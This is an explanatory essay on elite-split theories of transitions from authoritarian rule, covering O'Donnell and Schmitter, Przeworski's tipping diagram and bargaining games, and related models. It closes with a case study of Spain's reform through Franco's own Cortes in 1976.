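# Elite splits and softliner-hardliner bargains in transitions from authoritarian rule

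## The theory that dictatorships open when their rulers divide

A transition from authoritarian rule is the interval between a dictatorship and whatever regime follows it, which may be a democracy, another dictatorship or a revolutionary government. Huntington, in *How Countries Democratize*, counted over thirty countries that left authoritarian rule for democracy from 1974 to 1990, in Latin America, East Asia, and southern and eastern Europe. Political scientists disagree about what starts a transition. One influential theory holds that a dictatorship starts to open when its rulers split and one side looks for support outside the regime.

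The theory has four actors, two of which, hardliners and softliners, are inside the regime. Hardliners want to keep authoritarian rule as it is, by force if necessary. O'Donnell and Schmitter (1986) point out in *Transitions from Authoritarian Rule* that some hardliners are opportunists who care about office and its spoils. These opportunists can be won over with such rewards. The core hardliners are believers who find democracy repellent and keep plotting coups even after it arrives. Softliners accept some opening, usually because they have concluded that the regime will sooner or later need electoral legitimacy. In a dictatorship's early years, they may be just as willing as hardliners to use repression, and an observer may be unable to tell the two groups apart.

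The opposition includes moderates, who will accept a negotiated outcome that protects some interests of the old rulers, and radicals, who reject such guarantees and want a complete break. A regime faction's popular allies are the parties, unions, churches, voters or crowds whose support it seeks or uses. Political scientists use the term pact for an explicit agreement between the regime and the opposition, often among a few leaders, that limits what each side will do to the other.

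A regime liberalizes when it grants some rights, such as fair trials, free speech and the right to form associations, but keeps control of who governs. A country democratizes when its governments come to be chosen in free elections whose results no one can overturn. O'Donnell and Schmitter used Spanish puns to name two intermediate types. A *dictablanda* is a dictatorship that has liberalized without submitting to free elections, and a *democradura* is a democracy that restricts the freedoms of some groups or keeps some issues away from voters. Later writers call a regime hybrid if it holds multiparty elections but tilts or limits them in ways that make it fall short of democracy.

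Softliners typically want to liberalize and stop there, which is difficult because rights spread. Once a few people have criticized the government in public without being punished, others dare to do the same. A government that has conceded some rights also finds it harder to justify withholding the rest.

### From preconditions to choices

In the 1960s the leading accounts of democracy were about its preconditions. The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset held that a country had to modernize first. Barrington Moore traced democracy and dictatorship to agrarian class structures from centuries earlier. In *Transitions to Democracy*, Rustow (1970) separated the conditions that make democracy possible from those that make it thrive, and proposed a dynamic model of how it comes into being. The model required only one background condition, national unity, followed by three phases: preparation, a long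 political struggle; decision, in which leaders settle on democratic rules; and habituation, in which everyone gets used to them. Rustow's examples were older, slower democratizations, and his model did not require the struggle to begin inside the regime.

That idea came out of a project that Guillermo O'Donnell, an Argentine political scientist, and Philippe Schmitter, then at the University of Chicago, started in 1979 at the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars in Washington. The project held conferences until 1981 and produced four volumes in 1986. Adam Przeworski, a Polish-born political scientist who took part, described the first meeting in *Democratization Revisited*, a talk that the Social Science Research Council published. He recalled that about forty scholars attended and nobody mentioned Moore or Lipset, whose theories were too deterministic for people who wanted to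 know what movements could do to bring down dictatorships. *Guillermo O'Donnell's 'Thoughtful Wishing' about Democracy and Regime Change* (Biekart 2015) recounts that O'Donnell had already disagreed with Lipset in a 1973 book, which argued that industrial modernization in Latin America had tended to bring authoritarian rule. Coups in Chile, Uruguay and Argentina then seemed to support his argument.

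The project's members were open about having a political reason to prefer a theory of choices, but that reason is not evidence for or against the theory. Przeworski later tried to predict statistically which dictatorships would fall. Income per head predicted no transitions, and all the economic, political and cultural variables he could add predicted only two of the 49 collapses between 1950 and 1990. The failure of these structural forecasts does not by itself favor a theory of divided rulers, since a divided regime may be just as hard to spot in advance.

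### The claim

O'Donnell and Schmitter held that every transition begins as a result, "direct or indirect", of serious splits inside the regime, mainly between hardliners and softliners. The claim concerns only how transitions begin, and it treats division as necessary without claiming that it is sufficient. They added that opponents alone cannot force a transition on a regime that stays cohesive and remains able and willing to repress. They thought the only alternative to such a regime's survival was armed revolution.

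Brazil and Spain were their clearest cases. In both, senior figures in the regime decided to liberalize while the opposition was weak and disorganized.

Przeworski had already argued in *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, a working paper for the project, that loss of legitimacy is not enough to bring down a dictatorship, because people can despise a government and still have no way to remove it. He held that liberalization requires an open break in the ruling bloc, and he located the first critical threshold at "the move by some group within the ruling bloc to obtain support" from forces outside it. Cabinets in dictatorships often quarrel over budgets and promotions, but quarrels that stay within the government do not change the regime. A faction that recruits outsiders gives them a reason to organize and some hope of protection. The faction cannot count on choosing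 who responds, and Przeworski expected the first signal to set off a wider wave of mobilization.

Peru fits this theory. *Prospects for Democracy*, Middlebrook's rapporteur's report on the project's 1979 workshop, records one participant's observation that the Peruvian military had faced local protests ever since it took power in 1968. The protests became serious only when the regime's internal divisions became widely apparent and groups outside it saw a chance to ally with one of the factions.

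In O'Donnell and Schmitter's account, softliners begin by threatening the opposition. They offer a modest liberalization on their own terms and say they will cancel it if the opposition refuses. Some opponents believe the threat. As the opening proceeds, though, everyone can see that a return to full dictatorship would take a coup, and that the hardliners who led it would have to remove the softliners too. From then on, softliners and the opposition's moderates share an interest in preventing a coup, however much they disagree about everything else.

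### Why rulers divide

The split often begins as a disagreement about when to open the regime. O'Donnell and Schmitter argued that dictators after 1945 could no longer present their rule as a permanent alternative to democracy, as interwar fascists had, and instead justified repression by promising freedom later. Softliners would do best to open while the economy is growing and the government can hope to win votes. But at such times hardliners can argue most persuasively that there is no reason to take the risk, and softliners themselves partly agree. Many regimes therefore delay until something goes wrong.

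Succession is an obvious trigger, especially where a founding ruler has never set up a way to replace himself. Economic trouble is a less regular one. In Peru, Greece and Argentina, most people inside the regime had come to see it as a failure by its own standards, while the rulers of Brazil and Spain began to open while their regimes were relatively successful. O'Donnell and Schmitter found no economic result that predicts when a regime will open.

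O'Donnell and Schmitter conceded that military defeat had been the most frequent setting for transitions in the preceding decades, and that occupation by a foreign democracy was the most likely route to a democratic outcome. But they treated the Greek fiasco in Cyprus and Argentina's war over the Falklands as gambles by regimes that were already failing, so that division preceded defeat. That reading suits the theory, but defeat can also discredit commanders who were united until they lost.

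They thought foreign pressure was too unreliable to compel an opening. More than twenty-five years later, Schmitter partly took this back in *Reflections on 'Transitology'*, writing that outside organizations had been surprisingly successful at changing the incentives of domestic actors, above all in countries that hoped to join the European Union.

Where officers govern, the army is also divided between the military as a government and the military as an institution. The first consists of the officers who hold ministries and answer for prices, strikes and police methods. The second is everyone else in uniform, who need discipline, a working chain of command and promotions that do not depend on politics. The longer the generals govern, the more their disputes spread into the barracks, so an officer may want the army out of government to protect the army itself. O'Donnell and Schmitter thought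 such officers decisive if they were well placed and professionally respected, because hardliners would have to stage a coup against them with an army that was already divided.

Some members of a regime are freer to change sides than others. In *Speculations about the Prospective Demise of Authoritarian Regimes and Its Possible Consequences*, Schmitter expected those responsible for the regime's policies to defend it with violence, even against colleagues who were willing to compromise. People who have profited from the regime without running it are more likely to defect. They are few, they have resources, and they can act together if someone assures them that they will keep what they have.

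### The tipping diagram

The timing of a split still needs explaining, because the ruling group's members may have had the same interests for years. Przeworski addressed this with a diagram in the style of the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how each person's choice depends on how many others make it.

The diagram shows the position of one member of the ruling bloc. The horizontal axis gives the number of other members who take part in a move toward opening, and the vertical axis gives his benefit. One line traces that benefit if he takes part, the other if he does not. Let *k* be the number of participants the move needs in order to succeed. His possible fates are then these:

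| Others who move | He joins | He stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than *k* − 1 | The move fails and he pays for it | He keeps his place in power |
| Exactly *k* − 1 | The move succeeds and he shares the reward | The move fails and he keeps his place |
| *k* or more | The move succeeds and he shares the reward | The move succeeds and he is among the losers |

He should join if many others will move and stay out if few will. This holds for softliners and most hardliners. His opinion of the dictatorship affects his choice only in the middle row, where his own step decides the result. Przeworski therefore concludes that interests can remain stable throughout a transition and still predict poorly what people do, because expectations of success shift so fast.

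Przeworski put no values on the outcomes, but invented ones make the logic easier to see. Suppose a minister rates keeping his place at 10, joining a successful opening at 8, staying out of a successful one at 3, and joining a failed one at 0, so that he prefers the dictatorship to even a successful opening. Let *p* be the chance that enough others join for the opening to succeed, and ignore the rare case in which his own choice decides the outcome. Joining is worth 8*p* to him and staying out is worth 3*p* + 10(1 − *p*), so he joins once *p* exceeds two-thirds. A rise in *p* from 60 to 70 percent would therefore lead him to defect even though his preferences had not changed.

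Anything that changes *p* can therefore break the bloc, and Przeworski proposed that many supposed causes of transition are better understood as signals. Some are just rumors that somebody is about to act. Others, such as a coming economic crisis, strong foreign pressure or mass unrest, give every member good grounds to expect a conflict. A loss of legitimacy works as a signal only when it becomes visible, so private disaffection is not enough.

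The approaching death of a founding ruler is an especially good signal. If there are no settled rules of succession, each member of the bloc can see that a fight is coming and that his colleagues see it too, and he starts to wonder who is already making arrangements. Fear of moving too late is enough to start the first approaches to the opposition, even if nobody in the bloc has become a democrat.

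The diagram fits a palace coup as well as it fits an opening, and without values for the outcomes it can't be used to predict when anyone will move. Przeworski later built full game-theoretic models of the bargain between regime and opposition. The diagram can still include popular allies, since a faction backed by a party or a crowd may need fewer insiders, which lowers *k*.

### What a faction can promise

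Softliners who seek support outside the regime want something in return, usually protection. Przeworski argued that a democracy cannot guarantee anyone a particular policy. Party leaders who promise not to raise the top rate of tax can change their minds or lose the next election. The two sides can instead bargain over institutions, which affect each group's chances of getting the policies it wants. His example was Sweden between 1902 and 1907, when the Conservatives saw that they could not avoid some extension of the vote. They sought proportional representation as their guarantee, expecting it to keep the Liberals and Social Democrats from winning a majority.

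He saw a danger that such guarantees might have to be so strong that democracy would leave the social and economic order as it was. Schmitter later reached a similar conclusion, finding that the new democracies were much less threatening to propertied groups than he and others had expected.

### What would count against the theory

The clearest counterexample to the theory would be a regime that unarmed opponents forced to open even though its leaders were united and were able and willing to shoot. A dictatorship whose leaders agreed to hold free elections when no faction needed an outside ally would count against the theory almost as strongly, especially against Przeworski's version.

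The order of events is a harder problem. O'Donnell and Schmitter themselves reported that in Greece, Peru and Argentina around 1970 strong civilian opposition heavily influenced the decision to open, and that softliners gained control only after several putsches and purges. In his paper for the 1979 workshop, Schmitter went further and held that no regime collapses unless violence threatens it and its supporters. If protest regularly comes first and rulers then split over how to answer it, protest causes the opening by dividing the rulers. The words "direct or indirect" keep the claim true in such cases but make it much weaker. Scholars still dispute whether mass pressure or elite division usually comes first.

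Some dictatorships split and did not open. These cases don't refute the claim that a split is necessary for opening. But if the rulers of long-lived dictatorships divide as often as the rulers of those that democratize, splits explain little about why some opened. Researchers who study only transitions can't make that comparison.

Hindsight makes all of these tests too easy to pass. Softliners can look exactly like hardliners until the opening starts, and researchers who identify them by what they did next will find some in every transition. A fair test needs evidence of the factions from before the opening, such as dismissals, rival plans for the succession, or approaches to the opposition that one part of the regime hid from the other.

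## Game models of the bargain between regime and opposition

Przeworski's tipping diagram covers one insider deciding whether to break with his colleagues, but it leaves out the people he hopes to attract, who have their own plans. Przeworski added them in two games in *Democracy and the Market* (1991), which describes the task of a transition as reaching democracy without being killed by the people with guns or starved by the people who control production.

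A game model specifies the players, the choices open to each, and how each ranks the results. The theorist then looks for an equilibrium, a combination of choices from which no player would gain by switching alone. Przeworski has two such games, one for liberalization and one for what he called extrication, the negotiated exit from a dictatorship that is already losing control.

### The liberalization game

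Przeworski calls the softliners in this game liberalizers because they want to widen the dictatorship's base without ending it. They move first. Civil society, which he treats as a single player, responds, and the liberalizers may then have to choose again. The numbers below, which are invented for illustration and are not his, show how much the liberalizers value each outcome.

- The liberalizers stay closed, and the dictatorship continues as before: 3.
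- The liberalizers open, and society chooses how to respond.
  - Society enters the new institutions, which produces a broadened dictatorship: 4.
  - Society organizes independently, and the liberalizers choose again.
    - They reform, and a transition to democracy follows: 1.
    - They repress. This succeeds with probability 1 − *r*, for a value of 2, and ends in insurrection with probability *r*, for a value of 0.

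Solving such a game starts with the last choice. Repression is worth 2(1 − *r*) to the liberalizers, where *r* is the risk that it fails, and reform is worth 1, so they repress only if *r* is below one-half.

Now suppose that society also knows *r*, and that it likes transition best, a broadened dictatorship next, and repression much less. If *r* is below one-half, society knows that organizing independently will lead to repression, so it enters the official institutions instead. The liberalizers foresee this and open the regime. If *r* is above one-half, society organizes because it knows the liberalizers will give in. The liberalizers foresee this too and keep the regime closed, so there is no transition in either case.

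A transition therefore occurs only if someone miscalculates. Suppose the liberalizers estimate *r* at 0.3 and open the regime. Society organizes anyway, the crowds are far larger than expected, and the liberalizers revise *r* to 0.7. Repression is now worth only 0.6, so they reform, though they would have preferred to keep the regime closed. If instead society miscalculates, with *r* at 0.3 and the unions organizing because they wrongly believe the government won't dare to use force, repression is worth 1.4 and the liberalizers choose it. Przeworski listed Poland in 1981 among the openings that rulers reversed.

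Even when everyone estimates *r* correctly, the hardliners can misjudge a colleague's preferences. A liberalizer who privately values democracy at 3.5 will open the regime whatever *r* is, and will reform as soon as society organizes. Until then he has every reason to talk like the others, because the hardliners would stop him if they knew his preferences.

A misjudgment can also be a reasonable gamble that fails. Suppose the liberalizers are unsure whether society can force them to reform, and put the chance at *q*. Opening is then worth 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, which is more than 3 as long as *q* is below one-third. Nearly a third of such openings could end in transition even if the liberalizers estimated the odds correctly.

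The best historical evidence for the misjudgment result comes from Treisman (2020), *Democracy by mistake*, which examined all democratizations since 1800 and concluded that deliberate choice by rulers may help explain up to about a third of them. In more than two-thirds, the evidence suggested that rulers were trying to prevent democracy and made mistakes, roughly as the game predicts. But a reasonable bet that failed looks much like a blunder afterwards, and a count of democratizations leaves out the openings that worked as the rulers intended.

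### Why the risk is hard to judge

The value of *r* depends on how many people will protest and whether soldiers will fire on them, though soldiers' willingness to fire might matter less if security forces were automated. Even potential protesters don't know how many others will join. In *Democratization of Eastern Europe*, Hermansson (1992) explained this with the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model, in which each citizen has a threshold, the share of others who must be protesting before he joins.

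In an invented example, five of 100 citizens are civil rights activists who protest whatever happens. Ten will join once ten people are out, 30 once 15 are out, and 35 once 40 are out. The other 20 will never join. With these thresholds, the protest stays at five. If the danger falls slightly, so that the group of ten needs to see only five people, the crowd grows to 15, then 45, then 80, though almost nobody has changed their mind about the regime. Hermansson proposed that the 1989 demonstrations in Leipzig and Prague grew in this way, and noted that they startled the protesters as well as the authorities.

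This explains a surprise, but not why the police let the first 15 people stand there. Slantchev and Matush (2016), in *The Authoritarian Wager*, objected that cascade models tend to leave out the state. They argue that the East European governments still had obedient security forces but chose not to give the orders. They built a model in which that choice can be sensible.

In one model, a ruler does not know who supports him, so repression makes all political action riskier, including action on his behalf. His supporters already have a reason to stay at home, since the regime survives unless someone attacks it, and repression gives them another. His committed opponents have more to lose by doing nothing, and his supporters' passivity may embolden them. If he cannot repress hard enough to deter them, he may do better to stop repressing, which frightens his supporters into defending him. The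 result may be a stronger regime, his peaceful removal or a violent conflict. Only a fairly confident ruler takes this risk, while one whose position is already weak keeps repressing.

This result poses a difficulty for the theory that openings come from divisions among rulers, because the ruler in this model is one person. If a united government can open up politically as a calculated risk, an opening alone is not evidence of a split.

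Other theorists kept Przeworski's game and changed what the players know. Agress (2001), in *De-Autocratization and Violent Outcomes*, describes a version by Scott Gates and Brian Humes in which society cannot tell how committed the regime is to liberalizing. She argues for such versions because, with full information, coups and civil wars during openings should be rare, since the regime would open only when it was safe and society would mobilize only when it expected no violence. But she lists many countries, including Nigeria and El Salvador, where attempts to democratize met with internal conflict.

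Agress and Gates also let society mobilize against a regime that has stayed closed, whereas in Przeworski's tree staying closed is always safe. If staying closed carries an even chance of an uprising that forces a transition, its value in the illustration falls from 3 to 2, and the liberalizers will open whenever *q* is below two-thirds. Protest can then cause an opening even if no one in the regime changes preferences.

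In a model by the economists Buchheim and Ulbricht, outsiders judge how vulnerable the regime is. If it looks secure, few of them support a revolt, so insiders have little reason to reform. Both reform and revolt become more likely when the regime looks vulnerable, although insiders sometimes take a tough stance instead of making concessions.

### The extrication game

By the time rulers are negotiating their exit, both the regime and the opposition are divided. Przeworski's reformers are softliners in the regime who would accept democracy on certain terms. They can ally with the hardliners or with the opposition's moderates, and the moderates can ally with the radicals or with the reformers. The table gives rankings that fit his argument, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the reformers' rank listed first.

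| | Moderates ally with radicals | Moderates ally with reformers |
|---|---|---|
| Reformers ally with hardliners | The dictatorship survives unchanged: 2, 1 | The dictatorship survives with concessions: 4, 2 |
| Reformers ally with moderates | Democracy without guarantees: 1, 4 | Democracy with guarantees: 3, 3 |

Reformers do better allied with the hardliners whatever the moderates do. If the moderates have joined the radicals, reformers must choose between the old dictatorship and a democracy that offers them no protection. If the moderates are willing to work with the reformers, reformers can use them to win concessions at the hardliners' expense and still keep power. The moderates see that the reformers won't leave the hardliners and accept the concessions, since defeat alongside the radicals would be worse, so the equilibrium is a somewhat milder dictatorship.

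Guarantees alone won't draw a reformer with no voters away from the hardliners, because he would still be giving up office for a promise. But suppose reformers expect to do well in elections, and so prefer democracy with guarantees (a payoff of 4) to concessions (3). They will join the moderates if the moderates join them. Once the reformers are on their side, though, the moderates would rather turn to the radicals and drop the guarantees. The reformers would then go back to the hardliners, the moderates would seek concessions, and the cycle would start again, so no combination of choices is stable.

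The outcome depends on which side commits first. If the reformers must commit first, they stay with the hardliners because they expect the moderates to exploit any other choice. If the moderates can bind themselves first, the reformers leave the hardliners, and the result is democracy with guarantees. Reformers therefore need both voters and some reason to believe that the moderates will keep their word after the old rulers have given up the means to enforce it.

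Moderates may come to prefer democracy with guarantees if democracy without them would provoke an army coup. If the reformers are also electorally strong, the pact becomes the only equilibrium. The hardliners' threat, which at first keeps the dictatorship going, now helps hold the bargain together. Other models address whether promises not to punish departing rulers can last once that threat fades.

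Reformers may be wrong about their voters, as Marek Kaminski argued in his work on the electoral rules that Poland's communists accepted in 1989. Two players may also be too few to model some countries. Colomer's *Transitions by Agreement*, for example, models Spain with six groups of actors.

### Compromise without democrats

Hermansson doubted that any simple game of this kind could end in democracy unless the players already wanted it. He took up the question, from Przeworski's *Democracy as a Contingent Outcome of Conflicts* (1988), of whether two sides that would each prefer to rule alone could arrive at democracy as a tactical compromise. The essay defines a dictatorship by the ability of some person or organization to prevent outcomes that would badly hurt its interests.

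In Hermansson's version, the regime and the opposition each choose between compromise and confrontation. Democracy results only if both compromise. If only one confronts, it rules alone, and if both confront, there is civil war. He assumed that each side prefers democracy to both civil war and the other's rule. The players can still differ on whether they prefer ruling alone to democracy, and on whether they prefer civil war to the other's rule.

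A player whose first choice is to rule alone will always choose confrontation if the opponent compromises. Democracy is therefore an equilibrium only if both sides rank it first, and Hermansson concluded that it requires convinced democrats. When both sides would rather rule alone than compromise, and would rather fight than submit, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and end up with a result that both dislike.

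The extrication game fits Hermansson's scheme. Reformers who expect to win votes rank compromise first, and the moderates do not. Hermansson used the same combination of preferences to represent liberalization, and he too found no equilibrium. He saw that compromise could follow if the opposition chose first, but thought an agreement on that order was not very realistic. This seems too pessimistic, because an opposition party can publicly accept the old flag, the old constitution or a limit on prosecutions before the regime gives up anything of substance, and going back on such commitments would damage it.

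Hermansson also considered the objection that real politics repeats. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had popularized tit-for-tat, a strategy in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. In a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated without a fixed end, this can keep both sides cooperating. Hermansson answered that anyone who plays this way in effect prefers democracy and will defend it, if necessary by suspending it for a time. He kept his conclusion and added that convinced democrats must be ready to use undemocratic means.

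Suppose that the regime and the opposition each value ruling alone at 4 per round, democracy at 3, civil war at 2 and submission at 1, and that any breach of their bargain for democracy brings permanent conflict. If both keep the bargain, each gets 3 in every round. A side that breaks it gets 4 once and 2 from then on. If each round counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, keeping the bargain is at least as good as breaking it whenever *d* is at least one-half. Both sides would still rather rule alone, and they abide by democracy because they expect retaliation and care enough about the future. The argument assumes that the injured side can still retaliate, but a party whose leaders are in prison after a coup may be unable to.

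Hermansson's own explanation of 1989 did not depend on converts to democracy either. Before the collapse, both sides believed that an open conflict would end in the opposition's defeat, so the opposition submitted. After a certain point, both believed that it would end in the regime's overthrow, so the regime gave way, which was closer to a surrender than to a compromise. In terms of the liberalization game, everyone's estimate of *r* had gone from low to high.

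### Where the factions' preferences come from

All these games assume that some members of the regime mind democracy less than others. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson tried to derive such differences from economic interests. *Our Argument*, a chapter of their 2006 book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, begins with only two groups, the elites and the more numerous citizens, and assumes that democracy serves citizens better, usually by redistributing income. They distinguish de facto power, which comes from what a group can do by force, from de jure power, which comes from institutions such as the right to vote.

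Protesters have de facto power only while they are mobilized, so a government that promises them higher wages can break the promise the following year. An elite that fears revolution may therefore have to hand over de jure power, because citizens who can vote will be able to defend the concession later.

Softliners enter the model when incomes within the elite are unequal. In Acemoglu and Robinson's version, the very rich are the hardliners, and a middle class that shares power with them are the softliners. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the average income is 100, democracy would tax all incomes at 30 percent and divide the proceeds equally, and repression would destroy 20 percent of everyone's income. Under democracy, a landowner with an income of 1,000 would pay 300 in tax and get 30 back, a loss of 270, so he prefers repression, which would cost him 200. A manufacturer with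 an income of 150 would lose 15 under democracy and 30 under repression, so he prefers to extend the vote.

Explaining the split by differences in wealth gives researchers a cause they can look for before an opening starts. It also predicts that rising inequality within the elite should widen the split. But it fits poorly with O'Donnell and Schmitter's account, in which many of the factions were made up of officers and officials who did not differ much in wealth. The same logic can still apply to losses other than wealth. If democracy takes away immunity from prosecution, the officers who ran the interrogation centers have the most to lose and should be the hardliners. Schmitter reached much the same expectation without a model.

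### Protest as information for insiders

Interests of this kind change slowly, but regimes can split within a week. Brett Casper and Scott Tyson address these sudden splits in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'État* (2014), using a model in which protest gives elite members information as they decide whether to move against the leader. Each member has their own impression of how weak the leader is and wants to act only if enough others do.

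The minister from the tipping diagram, who defects once he thinks success is more than two-thirds likely, illustrates the mechanism. Suppose he starts with even odds that the regime is weak, and a move against the leader will succeed only if it is. Large protests occur 60 percent of the time under a weak regime and 20 percent of the time under a strong one. If he sees a large protest, Bayes' rule raises his estimate that the regime is weak to 75 percent, and he defects. If there is no large protest, his estimate falls to 33 percent. Because a protest is public, he also knows that his colleagues have seen it, which he could not learn from a private rumor.

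A protest's effect on his estimate depends on how surprising it is as well as its size, so the same crowd would change his estimate much less in a country where protest is easy. If large protests occurred 50 percent of the time under a strong regime, seeing one would raise his estimate that the regime is weak only to about 55 percent, and his choice would not change.

Protest can thus come first and have its effect by splitting the elite. But as with the tipping diagram, the split may lead only to a palace coup, so a theory of democratization still has to explain why the defectors would want allies outside the regime.

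Supporters of the regime have to coordinate too. Tyson and Smith (2016), in *Dual-Layered Coordination and Political Instability*, modeled opponents who can attack the regime and adherents who can make it harder to overthrow. Each group's willingness to act depends on what it expects of the other, so the regime's strength depends on these expectations. A general therefore cannot treat *r* as a fixed quantity to be measured in advance, because his own visible doubts may change it.

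### Choice, constraint and bluff

Collier and Norden (1992) gave an early, sympathetic assessment of this approach in *Strategic Choice Models of Political Change in Latin America*. They reviewed Przeworski's tipping diagram, which preceded his 1991 games, along with the economist Albert Hirschman's model of how reformers build coalitions and O'Donnell's model of how new democracies avoid coups. They admitted that the models rest on banalities, such as that politicians like to join the winning side, but valued them for connecting what every observer of politics knows to systematic theory.

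Przeworski himself saw limits to where the models apply. He held that a regime does not collapse until someone has organized an alternative that gives isolated individuals a real choice. Until then, the calculations in his diagram stay fixed. Collier and Norden added that economic constraints are sometimes so overwhelming that it is misleading to speak of leaders' discretion. They also pointed out that political odds, unlike those in a casino, depend on perception, and that a falling chance of success drives followers away but may make leaders try harder.

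Later critics also raised the point about constraints. Przeworski recalled in his talk for the SSRC that some of them were virulent about his neglect of long-term processes. Haggard and Kaufman (2016), in *Democratization During the Third Wave*, describe a return to theories about underdevelopment, inequality and ethnic division after many new democracies proved unstable. They argue for closer study of the political mechanisms that connect such conditions to democracy, including citizens' capacity for collective action. Game models can include these conditions. Inequality enters Acemoglu and Robinson's model through the payoffs, and a treasury that can't pay the police raises *r*.

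Hindsight makes softliners easy to find in any transition, and it is a more serious problem for game models. An analyst can suppose that rulers who reformed thought *r* was high and that rulers who used force thought it was low. Collier and Norden suggested a useful check for O'Donnell's model, comparing how likely outside observers thought a coup was with how likely politicians claimed it was. When politicians warn of a coup that observers consider improbable, the coup may be what Collier and Norden called a "paper tiger", a threat people invoke to block or promote some other change.

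In the extrication game, opposition moderates offer guarantees partly because they fear the hardliners, so softliners have an incentive to exaggerate what the hardliners might do. Their warnings are therefore weak evidence of the danger. Troop movements, intercepted orders and the hardliners' own correspondence are better evidence.

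## Spain: reform through Franco's own institutions, 1975 to 1981

General Francisco Franco won Spain's civil war in 1939 and ruled until he died on November 20, 1975. Within a year, his own parliament had voted to replace itself with a freely elected one. That vote is good evidence for O'Donnell and Schmitter's view that Spain's rulers began the opening themselves. The strikes of 1976 are the main evidence against it.

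Franco left a single legal party, the Movimiento, and a set of Fundamental Laws in place of a constitution. His chosen heir, Juan Carlos, became king. Franco's parliament, the Cortes, had about 530 members. Franco had appointed some, and others represented the official union, local government and professional bodies. Heads of household and married women elected only about a hundred.

### The factions at Franco's death

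The hardliners, whom the press nicknamed the "bunker", held that Franco's principles were permanent and that political parties would destroy national unity. Their split with the softliners was public well before Franco died. In February 1974 his last prime minister, Carlos Arias Navarro, promised a modest political opening. That April the former labor minister José Antonio Girón attacked Arias's more liberal colleagues as "false liberals" and infiltrators.

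The bunker's membership was less clear. Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez (2023) point out in *Funcionarios y procuradores en Cortes ante la reforma política de 1976* that nobody ever defined the group. A 1976 book on the bunker counted Torcuato Fernández-Miranda as a member, although he was then president of the Cortes and was helping to plan that body's abolition.

The softliners wanted to change the system by amending Franco's laws. The best known at first were three ministers in the king's first cabinet, Manuel Fraga, José María de Areilza and Antonio Garrigues. Sánchez Navarro (1990) argues in *The Political Transition of the Francoist Cortes* that the reformers broadly shared the opposition's aim of a pluralist democracy but differed over the method. This overstates how far Fraga shared that aim, since his plan combined an elected lower house with a senate chosen indirectly by regions, unions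 and cultural bodies.

The opposition ranged from Christian Democrats to the far left. It demanded a "rupture", in which a new government would restore freedoms, grant an amnesty and hold elections. The Socialists and the much better organized Communists proved to be moderates once the government was willing to bargain. The radicals included small revolutionary parties and ETA, the armed Basque separatist group that had assassinated Franco's prime minister Luis Carrero Blanco in 1973.

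### How Arias's reform failed

The king kept Arias as prime minister. Arias praised Franco as an unquestionable leader while promising a "Spanish democracy". He sent the Cortes a series of bills, the first of which allowed public meetings, though demonstrators still had to ask permission ten days ahead. It passed in May 1976 with four votes against.

Workers were meanwhile striking on a larger scale than at any time under Franco. Working hours lost to strikes rose roughly tenfold between 1975 and 1976. In March 1976 the police killed five people while breaking up a strikers' assembly in the Basque city of Vitoria. Fraga, who was responsible for public order as interior minister, lost much of his reputation as a reformer.

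The reform broke down in the Cortes. On June 9 members passed a bill to legalize political associations, and that afternoon they took up the change to the penal code that would make it effective. During the debate they learned of the assassination of a local Movimiento official in the Basque Country. The hardliners of the bunker attacked the penal code change, and Arias withdrew it against the advice of Fraga and Areilza. The code therefore still punished people for joining the parties that the new law permitted.

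Arias resigned at the start of July. The king had to choose his replacement from three names submitted by the very conservative Council of the Realm, and he picked Adolfo Suárez, the 43-year-old head of the Movimiento. The opposition was dismayed, share prices fell, and the leading reformers in the old cabinet refused to serve under Suárez. Suárez filled his government with little-known young Christian Democrats.

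### The Law for Political Reform

Suárez replaced the series of bills with a single bill of five articles. It declared the people sovereign and created a two-chamber parliament. Voters would elect 350 deputies and 207 senators, and the king would appoint more senators. The bill did not repeal Franco's laws. Blakeley (2016), in *«Vestir el muñeco»*, explains that Fernández-Miranda presented it as the eighth Fundamental Law, although its contents nullified the other seven. It was titled a law "for" reform, Blakeley adds, because it created only the means of change.

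The legal basis for reform was Franco's Law of Succession of 1947, which allowed changes to the Fundamental Laws if the Cortes approved them and voters agreed in a referendum. Three days before Franco died, the Supreme Court noted in an unrelated free-speech case that the same procedure could be used to repeal those laws. Reformers could therefore tell Cortes members who had sworn to uphold Franco's principles that voting for reform would not break their oath.

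Blas Piñar and others in the bunker disagreed, arguing in the November debate that the bill was a break with the regime disguised as a reform. Members could hardly have misunderstood what they were voting on, yet they passed the bill by 425 votes to 59, with 13 abstentions (Cortes Españolas, 1976).

Members of the Cortes backed the reform bill partly because of what they hoped to gain. Ministers canvassed them one by one for weeks, and one senior official took charge of about 60. Many came away thinking they could have a career under the new system. The bill let the king appoint 40 senators, the same number of seats that Franco's personal appointees held on the Movimiento's National Council. The Council endorsed the bill by 80 votes to 13. The government also made clear that it would give opponents no help or office.

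The most important concession went to Alianza Popular, a new right-wing party with about 100 allies in the Cortes. They wanted elections by majority vote, which they expected to favor them, and one of their leaders threatened that they would abstain. The government kept proportional representation but agreed to a threshold for winning seats and a minimum number of deputies for each province, which favored conservative rural areas. The threat was serious because the bill needed the votes of two-thirds of those present. As Contreras observed the next day in his press report, *Victoria de la democracia*, an abstention in effect counted as a no. With 497 present, the bill needed 332 votes, and without those 100 it would have had about 325.

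Ambition was not the only reason members voted yes. Ponce Alberca and Selma Páez examined the 159 members who were career civil servants and could return to secure jobs. If members were mainly trading votes for seats, this group should have been harder to win over. But 82 percent of them voted yes, compared with 80 percent of the whole Cortes, and among the civilians over 87 percent did. Age mattered more, since nobody under 55 in the group voted no. Most members of the Cortes had also spent their careers approving whatever the government proposed.

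The political scientist Ignacio Sánchez-Cuenca compared members' votes on Arias's bills with their votes on Suárez's and concluded that they mainly wanted to be on the winning side. Arias's series of separate bills had made it hard to tell which side would win, but Suárez submitted a single bill, and newspapers forecast that it would pass. The members' behavior follows the pattern in Przeworski's tipping diagram.

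The government had also prepared for defeat. In August an aide gave Suárez a study of what to do if the Cortes obstructed him, and later plans included dissolving it. Members who suspected this had even less reason to resist.

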